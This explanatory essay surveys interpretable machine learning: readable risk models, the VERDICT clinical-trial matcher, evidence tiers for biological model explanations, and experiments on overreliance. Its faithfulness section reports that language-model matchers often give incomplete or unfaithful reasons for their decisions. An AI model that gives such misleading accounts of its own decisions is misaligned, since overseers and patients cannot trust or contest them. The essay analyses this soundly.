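Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

A readable rule can still be unfair, but a defence lawyer can challenge it. She can see that the first rule counts against every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and argue that this is unjust. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know that. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, a form with 130 entries has about a 73%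 chance of containing at least one mistake, and a form with three entries has about a 3% chance.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly. She allows that some field may need a complete black box, but says she has not yet found such a field.

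*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy as contentious. Some hold that simpler models lose accuracy, while others say the loss seldom shows up in practice. An old result supports Rudin. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand showed in the 2000s that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may be too little for cancer screening, even if it is enough for a marketing list.

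Newer comparisons suggest that how much performance is lost by using a readable model depends a lot on which one is picked. *XNNTab* (2025) compares a new interpretable neural network with XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on seven datasets, using a score that runs from 0 to 1. The new network trailed XGBoost on six of the seven, by 0.02 or less on five of them and by 0.064 on the other. Logistic regression, the classic readable model, came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets but scored only 0.358 on another, where XGBoost scored 0.974. Someone who tried only logistic regression on that dataset would wrongly conclude that readable models perform far worse than black-box ones.

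*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports the smallest loss in performance. Its models make predictions by weighting past cases, and a user can inspect the weights. Across 55 datasets, they stayed within 0.12 percentage points of the closest black-box equivalent and about half a point below the best version of the black box. But a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar. A doctor can see that a prediction relied on patients 14 and 92, but not why the network treated them as similar to her own patient. This explains much less than the three rules for Broward County do.

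Leaderboard results look less favorable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The top four were all neural networks or large collections of decision trees. An ensemble of all the methods beat each one alone, so the strongest predictor was also about the hardest to interpret. However, the ranking uses Elo, the chess rating system, which estimates how often one method beats another but gives little information about the margin. A method could therefore rank low even if it lost nearly every comparison by a very small amount.

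In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found a more practical difficulty. No method was consistently best at classification, which means sorting cases into categories such as "investigate" and "don't investigate", and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. An agency that wants a readable model should therefore expect to try several methods.

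On tabular data, a well-chosen interpretable model seems to match a black box's accuracy or fall short by up to a couple of percentage points, and occasionally by more. A shortfall of half a point means 500 extra errors in 100,000 decisions, so the interpretable model is worth using only if people find or prevent at least that many errors by reading it. But the shortfall is usually small enough to put the burden of proof on whoever is selling the black box. Rudin proposes two rules that would do so. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker, which seems hard to object to, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

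### Handing the decision to a solver

Neither rule helps much when the evidence is prose. To decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial, someone has to compare a doctor's notes with a list of written criteria, and language models are the obvious tool for reading both. In September 2026, researchers from Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic proposed using them for the reading only. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system in which language models translate the text into logic and a conventional program makes the decision. That program is a solver, which works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. VERDICT works in five steps:

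1. Language models break the trial's criteria into the smallest conditions anyone could check, such as an age threshold, and join them into a formula, φ. Each condition keeps a link to its source text.
2. They then look for each condition in the patient's record. A condition is "observed" if the record settles it, "imputed" if a policy on missing information supplies a value, and "unresolved" otherwise. The observed and imputed values make up a second formula, S.
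3. The solver checks whether φ and S can both be true. If so, the patient is eligible. It may give unresolved conditions whatever values make this possible.
4. A related solver finds the fewest facts in S that would have to change to reverse the decision. These are the pivotal conditions. The values it gives to unresolved conditions are the assumptions.
5. A language model writes all this up for the clinician and passes the decision through unchanged.

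A hypothetical trial requires patients to be 18 or over, have stage IV cancer, and have creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) within a set limit. A 60-year-old patient has stage III cancer, and her record contains no creatinine result. The hospital has no policy on missing blood tests.

φ = (age ≥ 18) ∧ (stage = IV) ∧ (creatinine ≤ limit)

S = (age = 60) ∧ (stage = III)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The two formulas can't both be true, because the stage can't be both III and IV, so the decision is "ineligible". The second solver keeps φ fixed and removes as little of S as possible. It keeps her age and removes only her stage, so the stage is the pivotal condition. To satisfy φ, it must also add the condition that her creatinine is within the limit, and this added condition is the assumption.

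A policy on missing tests would change the result. If the hospital treats a missing creatinine result as too high, S gains a third statement, and the answers are different:

| Patient | Missing result left open | Missing result counted as too high |
|---|---|---|
| Stage III | Ineligible; her stage would have to change | Ineligible; her stage and her creatinine would both have to change |
| Stage IV | Eligible, assuming creatinine is within the limit | Ineligible; her creatinine would have to change |

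The decision for the stage IV patient depends entirely on the hospital's policy on missing tests. An ordinary language model would probably apply an unstated policy, and a different one on different days. VERDICT is a real advance because it requires someone to choose a policy and records where that policy applied.

The case also shows a weakness in the write-up for the clinician. According to the appendix, it covers assumptions when the patient is eligible and pivotal conditions when she is ineligible. Our patient's doctor would read that the stage rules her out, but might not read that reversing the decision also depends on a blood test nobody has done. If that test shows that her creatinine is too high, she will still be ineligible even if the cancer reaches stage IV.

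The other weakness is that the solver counts every change as equally large, so repeating a blood test counts the same as having one's cancer spread. Rudin makes a related complaint about telling rejected loan applicants that $1,000 less debt would have changed the decision, because the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another. The VERDICT paper warns against giving pivotal conditions to patients as clinical guidance, since a patient could take them as advice to seek or delay treatment in order to qualify.

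### Accuracy and self-faithfulness

The team tested VERDICT on 552 pairs of patients and trials derived from the SIGIR 2016 benchmark and 363 from the TREC 2021 benchmark. The table gives F1, a score that combines the share of eligible patients a system finds with the share of patients it selects who are eligible.

| Benchmark and language model | VERDICT | Best matcher using a language model alone |
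|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| TREC, GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT ranked first in every comparison, so making the decision checkable didn't reduce accuracy here. Its lead with GPT-4.1 was within the margin of error, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a stronger model working alone might catch up. Using a solver isn't enough to ensure high accuracy, since another solver-based system that the team adapted scored below the best language-model matcher on all three TREC comparisons.

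The team also ran the usual faithfulness test on each matcher's stated reasons. The paper calls a matcher self-faithful if changing what it cited reverses its decision. The researchers took patients whom a matcher had rejected and extracted its stated reasons. One language model then rewrote each record to remove only those reasons, a second checked the rewrite, and the matcher judged the patient again. A clinician later reviewed a sample of the rewrites, and the team used the results to adjust the rates.

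| Matcher | Rejections reversed | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30) |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list what would have to change | 57.7% | 55.8% (44–67) |
| Chain of thought, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56–84) |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41–61) |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82) |
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95) |

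Even the best language-model matcher still rejected the patient about a third of the time after the researchers had removed every reason it gave. Some of those reasons may have been true but incomplete, as when a patient fails three criteria and the matcher lists only one. An incomplete reason is hardly better for the patient than a false one, because she fixes the stated problem and is rejected again.

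VERDICT's own rate appears only in an appendix. The main text gives a theorem that the rate is 100% within the formal representation. The 84.3% was measured with the whole system rereading the altered record, and the team attributes the shortfall mainly to faulty rewriting or reading. The adjusted figure is shaky because the clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 VERDICT rewrites reviewed, compared with at least three quarters for every other matcher. VERDICT reversed its decision in 4 of those 7 cases (57%), but that percentage means little because the team deliberately sampled reversed and unreversed cases in roughly equal numbers. VERDICT is probably more self-faithful than its rivals, though its adjusted interval overlaps with the best rival's. The team also tested only rejections, so nobody knows how often an "eligible" decision would change to "ineligible" when it should.

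### Following the rules, and pleasing the clinician

VERDICT has a clearer advantage in consistency. The researchers wrote explicit policies for missing information and measured how often two language-model matchers reached the decision those policies required. Putting the policies in the prompt hardly helped, and one matcher got slightly worse. The matchers did best when the researchers gave them the policy's result for every condition and left them only to combine the results, but even then they reached the required decision only 71% to 81% of the time. A hospital that pastes a careful policy into a prompt should expect the model to depart from it in at least one decision in five. A solver can't depart from the policy, provided the conditions and values it receives are right.

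The appendix gives an example of such a departure. A 10-year-old boy had typical symptoms of sleep apnoea, and the trial's criteria set no age limit. LLMMatch rejected him because the trial did not specifically include children. VERDICT had no such condition in its formula and found him eligible, which matched the reference label.

The evidence that clinicians prefer VERDICT's explanations is weaker. One clinician compared them with those of two rival systems, using 16 patient-trial pairs for each rival, without knowing which system had written each explanation. VERDICT won 13 and tied 3 against ZSPM, and won 11, tied 2 and lost 3 against LLMMatch. The clinicians who reviewed material for the study were coauthors who knew its aims, and only one of them checked the reference labels. VERDICT's decision disagreed with the reference label in 16 of the 32 comparisons, and the clinician still preferred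 its explanation in 13 of those. The team takes this as evidence that the explanations are useful in their own right. It also means a clinician can prefer an explanation for a decision that is probably wrong, and the study didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone notice such errors.

### What "by construction" covers

The paper calls VERDICT's decisions "accountable by construction", but the guarantee is only that the decision follows from the formulas. If a language model misreads the trial or the record, the solver will reason correctly from that mistake.

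VERDICT does make such mistakes, although another language model, acting as judge, found that it had translated 94.3% of 348 criteria correctly. A typical trial in the TREC set has nine criteria, so if errors fall independently, about two trials in five would contain at least one faulty criterion. In at least 4 of the 40 trials examined, VERDICT dropped part of a numerical range, for instance turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". The solver would then prove a 70-year-old eligible. Most faults make no difference to a given patient, and translation errors changed only 10 of the 363 TREC decisions. VERDICT applies a faulty criterion to every patient matched to that trial, but someone who spots the fault can correct it once for all of them, which nobody can do with a model that reasons afresh each time.

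Missing information caused more trouble. The team traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the TREC labels:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information, resolved differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| Benchmark labels broader than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Criteria or records misread | 10 |
| Criteria that no record could settle | 3 |
| Trial text incomplete | 1 |

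Logic doesn't determine what to conclude when a record lacks information. In one published example, a 65-year-old man had sudden chest pain and breathlessness after a hip replacement, and the trial was for patients with a confirmed clot in the lung. VERDICT classified him as eligible, although his record confirmed only one of the main requirements, that he was an adult. It listed a dozen items to check at his visit, including the clot. The reference label was also "eligible", and this is a defensible way to decide whom to invite for screening. But anyone who read only the word "eligible" would badly overestimate how much had been confirmed.

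The opposite policy, counting silence as failure, disadvantages patients with thin records, and the paper notes that how full a record is depends on factors such as insurance, language and continuity of care. The team couldn't measure this effect because the patients in both benchmarks are fictional. Their descriptions are also short and tidy, typically about 70 words in one set and 136 in the other. A real hospital record can run to hundreds of pages and contain contradictions, so VERDICT would rely more on its language models, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

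People can build a system whose every reasoning step can be checked. With three rules and a table, they can check everything. When the source is prose, a solver can prove the last part of the reasoning, but a person still has to compare the first part with the source text. VERDICT makes it possible to do that one condition at a time, which a chain of thought doesn't.

The VERDICT paper calls a decision accountable if others can examine, justify and contest it. Bovens's definition also requires a forum with power over whoever made the decision. VERDICT would give such a forum excellent material, but it doesn't create one. Rudin's stronger rule comes closer, because a company selling a black box would have to answer for it if an equally accurate readable model existed.

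The difference matters most for patients whom the software wrongly rejects. Staff at the trial site will probably notice a wrongly accepted patient when they screen her, but a wrongly rejected patient may never learn that she was considered. As the team acknowledges, nobody reviews patients the software never puts forward. The team recommends that hospitals not use the system to deny patients a clinician's review without human verification or a route of appeal. The software provides neither, so the hospital would have to.

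## What can interpretation establish about AI models used in biology?

The sponsors of a clinical trial write its entry criteria, so a reviewer can read them to determine whether software applied them correctly. There are no such written criteria for how a heart cell behaves. Biologists who interpret a model trained on genes or tissue usually want to learn about the organism, and they may not be able to do so even from a perfectly faithful account of the model.

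### Explaining the model and explaining the organism

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, because pneumonia was more common among the patients scanned there. Saying that an image came from the emergency room would correctly explain why the model predicted pneumonia, but not why the patient had it. An explanation can also point to the disease but be wrong about the model, as when a heat map highlights a tumour that played no part in the model's answer.

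Boge and Mosig want explanations of medical AI to meet the standard of scientific explanations, which an experiment could prove wrong. Their main example is scurvy. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, but doctors disputed the remedy for more than a century afterward because it sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Lemon juice stopped working after it was boiled, for instance, or touched copper. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and ended the dispute. Lithium's mechanism, by contrast, is still unclear, though trials support its use for bipolar disorder.

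Lithium also shows that doctors can reasonably use a treatment they can't explain. Boge and Mosig accept that some AI systems may likewise perform well for years with only trials to support their use. They expect the need for an explanation to become obvious when a system fails and nobody knows why.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks claims about cause and effect on three levels. The lowest is association, such as the fact that people with a certain gene variant tend to have thicker hearts. The second is intervention, written p(B | do(A)), which is the probability of B when someone brings A about rather than observing it. The highest is the counterfactual, such as whether this patient's heart would have been normal without the variant. Most diagnostic models learn only associations, so a faithful explanation of one gives only an association, however sophisticated it looks.

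Boge and Mosig propose turning the explanation into a hypothesis about the original sample. If a heat map highlights part of a tissue slide, the hypothesis might be that this part is tumour. A laboratory can then stain the same tissue for known cancer genes and check whether they appear in the highlighted part. Even if they do, the test doesn't show whether the model used the tumour. In the pathology studies that Boge and Mosig reviewed, researchers could have run such tests but hadn't done so systematically.

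### Five tiers of evidence

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose TRUST, a five-tier grading scheme that covers both the model and the world. The later tiers require stronger outside evidence.

1. **Task-aligned foundations.** The model predicts well, including for important subgroups. The explanation is faithful to the model and useful to particular people for a particular task.
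2. **Rigorous epistemic grounding.** Independent experts review the explanations, preferably without knowing which are real, in a form that lets them get through a large number.
3. **Unifying semantic understanding.** Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and people from different fields understand them in the same way. "Bias", for example, means one thing to a statistician and another to a regulator.
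4. **Scope transferability.** The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where researchers already know the right answer.
5. **Targeted prospective validation.** The explanation suggests a new experiment or intervention, someone carries it out, and the result confirms the explanation.

The scheme ranks expert approval three tiers below a successful experiment, which seems right, since an expert may approve an explanation merely because it is plausible. But the scheme grades methods, and a method with top grades can still produce a false explanation in a particular case.

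### Iterative random forests

Sanchez and Yu's main example is the iterative random forest, a method designed to find factors that act together. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues presented it in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017). An ordinary random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and combines their votes into an answer. The iterative version trains several forests in turn. Features that were important in one forest are more likely to be selected in the next, so the trees gradually come to use a consistent set of features.

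The method then looks for features that often appear on the same path through a tree. It picks cases at random from one class, such as "active", and keeps only the features that all their paths share. If two proteins appear together on 80% of those paths, they remain after five picks about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), compared with 0.03% for a pair that appears on 20%. The method can therefore find frequent combinations without checking every possible one, which would be a huge task in one of the team's datasets, where there were more than 100 billion possible combinations of six features.

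Finally, the researchers repeat the analysis on B resampled versions of the data and give each combination S a stability score:

sta(S) = number of resamples in which S turns up / B

A score of 1 means that the combination turned up every time. This guards against flukes, but a misleading pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as the one involving the emergency-room machine, would also score 1.

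Basu and colleagues first tried the method on fruit-fly embryos. They wanted to predict which of 7,809 stretches of DNA were active enhancers, which control when and where genes switch on. The model's inputs included where 23 transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) attach to the DNA. In the half of the data held back for testing, 71% of the stretches that the model classified as active were correctly classified.

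One of the combinations it found involved the proteins Krüppel, Giant and Zelda. Fewer than 10% of the stretches were active where Krüppel was scarce, whatever the levels of the other two, but the share rose as high as 60% where all three were plentiful. The researchers read this as a rule that some enhancers need all three proteins, but they caution that their data came from whole embryos and that such combinations don't necessarily mean the proteins physically interact.

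The method also found 20 stable pairs of transcription factors, and earlier studies had already reported 80% of them as physical interactions. This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many of the other possible pairs (23 factors make 253) earlier studies had also reported, since biologists have studied some of these proteins intensively. A later version, signed iterative random forests, also records whether a high or a low level of each factor matters. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) reports that, in a similar check against known biology, this version recovered every link in the fly's gap gene network with the correct sign.

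The second case was RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts up the RNA copy of a gene and joins selected pieces, called exons. Basu and colleagues predicted which of 23,823 exons human cells tended to keep. On a score that combines precision with the share of kept exons found, the iterative forest reached 0.51 and an ordinary one 0.44. The analysis recovered the role of a chemical mark already known to affect splicing and produced a new combination of six factors that appeared in half the resamples. The team presented its new combinations as hypotheses for later experiments, so the splicing work establishes much less about cells than about the model.

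### From a weak model to a laboratory test

The strongest case is *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a study of thickening of the heart muscle. The team looked for epistasis, meaning that the effect of one gene depends on another. They used a neural network to measure heart muscle from scans of 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They then used conventional genetic analysis to narrow 15 million variants to 1,405. Finally, they trained a signed iterative random forest on those variants to tell people with unusually heavy heart muscle from those with unusually light heart muscle.

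The forest was right about 55% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%, even though the researchers had excluded people with mid-range heart mass. That is too inaccurate for diagnosis, but the forest generally beat the alternatives they tried, so they judged that it had learned something worth interpreting. They had first tried to predict diagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, and dropped the attempt when no method beat guessing. This was good practice, because any explanation of a model that has learned nothing is an explanation of noise. Sanchez and Yu present the case as one about that disease, although the model predicted heart mass in a general population.

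Wang and colleagues divided people into "heavy" and "light" groups at three cut-offs and kept only the results that held at all three. Three interactions remained, all involving a little-studied gene, CCDC141. Sanchez and Yu report that cardiovascular biologists reviewed the suggested genes and pairs blind, alongside middle-ranked and random interactions as negative controls.

Then came the intervention. Euan Ashley, who led the work at Stanford, says in Stanford University's *Researchers investigate genetic interactions linked to heart disease* (2026) that to show causality scientists have to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". The team grew heart muscle cells from people with and without a mutation that causes cardiomyopathy. They silenced genes singly and in pairs, sent the cells down a narrow channel past a high-speed camera, and measured their size. The 2023 preprint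 gives these reductions in median size for CCDC141 and IGF1R, the pair that the model ranked highest:

| Genes silenced | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 alone | No effect | 3.2% |
| IGF1R alone | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Both | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| The two single effects added together | 6.6% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing both genes changed median cell size by more than the two single effects combined, as epistasis predicts. In diseased cells, the joint effect was exactly the sum, as expected if the genes acted independently. Wang and colleagues report that a statistical test found non-additive effects in both kinds of cell. They also found that silencing the pair shrank large cells more than small ones, while silencing just one gene did not. The evidence for an interaction in diseased cells therefore comes from these two results, since the median sizes don't show one.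 The team also reports non-additive effects for CCDC141 and a third gene, TTN.

Another limitation is that the experiment silenced whole genes, whereas the model used common variants, many of which may alter a gene's activity only a little. The results are good evidence that these genes affect the size of heart cells and some evidence that they do so jointly, but they don't show that the variants thicken people's hearts in the way the model implies. Wang and colleagues add that they studied only people of White British ancestry and couldn't repeat the genetic analysis elsewhere, because no other large group had both the scans and the genetic data.

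Interpretation was still valuable here because it reduced millions of variants to a few pairs that a laboratory could afford to test. It produced the lead even though none of the variants linked to IGF1R had reached statistical significance in the conventional analysis. Most of the reason to believe the lead came from the experiment.

### Who graded the methods

Sanchez and Yu grade the iterative random forest and three methods for interpreting language models.

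| Tier | Iterative random forest | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Expert grounding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Shared understanding | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Transferability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

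The method with the best grades comes from Yu's own group, and Sanchez and Yu say that developing it inspired the principles behind TRUST, so it was likely to do well. Yu also helped develop the other three methods, which means she had no obvious motive to grade them harshly, but grades from people with no stake in any of the four would be more convincing.

The top grade for prospective validation looks too high for the fruit-fly work. Sanchez and Yu cite the 80% of pairs that matched earlier experiments, but a match with earlier results isn't prospective. For the heart study, they count four of five suggested genes and gene pairs as confirmed in the laboratory. That is the right kind of evidence, but with only five tests, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

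### Where the language-model methods fall short

CD-T finds the internal components of a language model that matter most to an output. Researchers applied it to a model that assigns a Gleason score, a grade for prostate cancer, from pathology reports. Urologists agreed that the words CD-T highlighted were relevant to the diagnosis. But the underlying explanation is a circuit of attention heads, which pass information between words. Sanchez and Yu see no clear evidence that doctors can translate such a circuit into clinical reasons. Nobody had used CD-T to produce a recommendation that an experiment could test.

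SPEX hides different combinations of words and measures how the output changes. On questions that require facts from several documents, it was 20% more faithful than methods that score each word separately. However, its results are hard to read because they describe interactions among many words. The researchers compared them with supporting facts marked by human annotators, but those annotations listed words without showing how they interact. SPEX may therefore describe the model well without giving an explanation that anyone can use.

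Generative causal testing (GCT) has the opposite problem. Researchers train a model to predict activity in parts of the brain from text, find the phrases it predicts will excite one region most, and have a language model summarise them as a concept such as "body parts". A language model then writes stories about that concept, and the researchers check in a brain scanner whether the region responds. The summary may be unfaithful to the predictive model, oversimplifying what it learned or inventing something it didn't. But if the region responds as predicted, the researchers have still learned something about the brain. The success rate varied and was generally below 80%, but GCT at least tests its explanations in a way that can show they are wrong.

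Iterative random forests have an advantage over larger models because each feature already has a name, such as that of a gene or protein. With a neural network trained on raw sequences, somebody has to work out what each internal feature represents before a laboratory can test it. The Jacobian lens might help with this, but the words it shows would still be a hypothesis about the protein.

### Misuse, access and synthetic DNA

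Passing all five tiers does not limit how people can use an explanation. If a vaccine researcher can learn from it which features of a virus matter, so can anyone else who reads it. Better interpretation may even make a model easier to misuse, because a tested explanation is more useful than a prediction alone, whatever the purpose. Preventing misuse is therefore mainly a job for the people who control access to the models and to the materials needed to act on their output.

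A developer that runs a biological model on its own servers can check who its users are, keep records and cut off access. It gives up most of that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download, so publishing is the decision it should have to answer for. Suppliers of synthetic DNA provide a second point of control, because a design can't infect anyone until it is physically made. They can check whether an order resembles a known hazard and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Neither check requires understanding how a model produced the design, although the first is harder when a new design doesn't resemble any known hazard.

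The rules on DNA orders have been weaker and less settled than this role would suggest. In 2024, the White House science office issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for enforcement in place of suppliers' own assurances. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

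Conditions on public grants don't bind buyers who pay privately, and a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Suppliers would be accountable in Bovens's sense only if a regulator had the power to inspect their screening and penalise them for filling orders they should have refused.

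## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Wang and colleagues could test their model's suggestions in a laboratory, but a doctor reading an AI system's advice has only a few minutes and her own training to judge it. To protect her patients, explanations have to help her tell good advice from bad in that time. Researchers have run many experiments on whether they do, and a common finding is that explanations make people follow advice more often without making them better at noticing when it is wrong.

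### Two rates instead of one score

In a typical experiment, people make a series of decisions for which the researchers know the right answers. One group gets an AI system's advice, another gets the advice with an explanation, and sometimes a third gets no help. The researchers include some wrong advice and count how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. Calibrated reliance requires both rates to be high. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

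If there are only two possible answers, anyone who overrides wrong advice lands on the right one, so:

share of decisions correct = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Let p be the share of advice that is right, F the share of right advice that people follow, and O the share of wrong advice that they override. Suppose two doctors each get advice on 100 scans, and the advice is right on 80.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
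|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Second doctor | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |

The second doctor has the better score, although she has almost stopped catching errors. A doctor who accepted all the advice without reading it would score 80. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise their accuracy. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers can't tell whether people judged the advice better or just accepted more of it.

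Some medical studies can't show whether people evaluated the AI's advice or blindly agreed with it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who always followed it would have had a perfect score. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found that researchers measured clinicians' accuracy with AI much more often than whether they agreed with its advice. Only five studies measured accuracy, agreement and attitudes together.

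Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't reliably show how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2021 finding by Gaube and colleagues that clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 studies that measured over- or underreliance by what people did. The remedies tested had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices.

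### Used cars and the pull of agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates in unusual detail. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience buying or evaluating cars, but none were dealers. Each saw 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts set the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

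The system was multi-modal, meaning it used more than one kind of input. GPT-5.1 judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. The third judgement was the official advice. The researchers split people into four groups of 60, varying whether they also saw the first two judgements and whether the advice came with a written explanation.

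| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and partial judgements | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three, each judgement explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rises down the table, while the share of errors caught is lower in the last row than in the first. Across all groups, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%. Explanations improved overall accuracy, as the researchers had predicted, but apparently by making people more likely to agree with the AI. Every group would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting all the advice.

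The small fall in overrides, to 181 out of 480 instead of 192, could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so explanations may have helped people catch a few more errors, but probably not many.

The partial judgements were more clearly harmful. They cut overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and the whole effect came from cars on which the two partial judgements agreed. When people saw that agreement, they followed right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed it to be right equally often whether or not the partial judgements agreed. People may have taken them for two independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Seeing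 the judgements disagree might have served as a warning, but it had almost no effect.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that both displays gave people information about the system's reasoning but no new evidence about the car. Their participants also had little reason to be careful. They received £2.50 however well they did, and nobody told them which answers had been right.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

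Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations helped people catch errors in some experiments. They think people choose, often without noticing, whether to accept advice or engage with the task, based on the effort and likely reward. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. It should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

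Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time in the main studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. Following a highlighted path until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size.

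Writing out the same route as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, since people had to trace it themselves. A third version turned the line blue once it had crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw that version. The result suggests that people rarely accept advice they can plainly see is wrong.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the advice is wrong one time in five, someone who catches every error gains an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. By the same reasoning, we should expect people to check more accurate systems less. If the advice were wrong one time in a hundred, catching every error would gain only half a cent per maze, even at the higher rate, and most people would reasonably stop checking.

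### How far this carries over to medicine

The maze explanations proved or disproved the answer, which few medical explanations do. Anyone who sees the line cross a wall knows the exit is wrong. But a doctor who sees a heat map on a chest X-ray still has to read the X-ray to decide whether the patient has pneumonia, so the heat map saves her little work. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that they deliberately used perfect explanations, which real systems don't provide.

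Their account therefore predicts that heat maps will do little to help doctors catch errors, and the best-known clinical experiment fits this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

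| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

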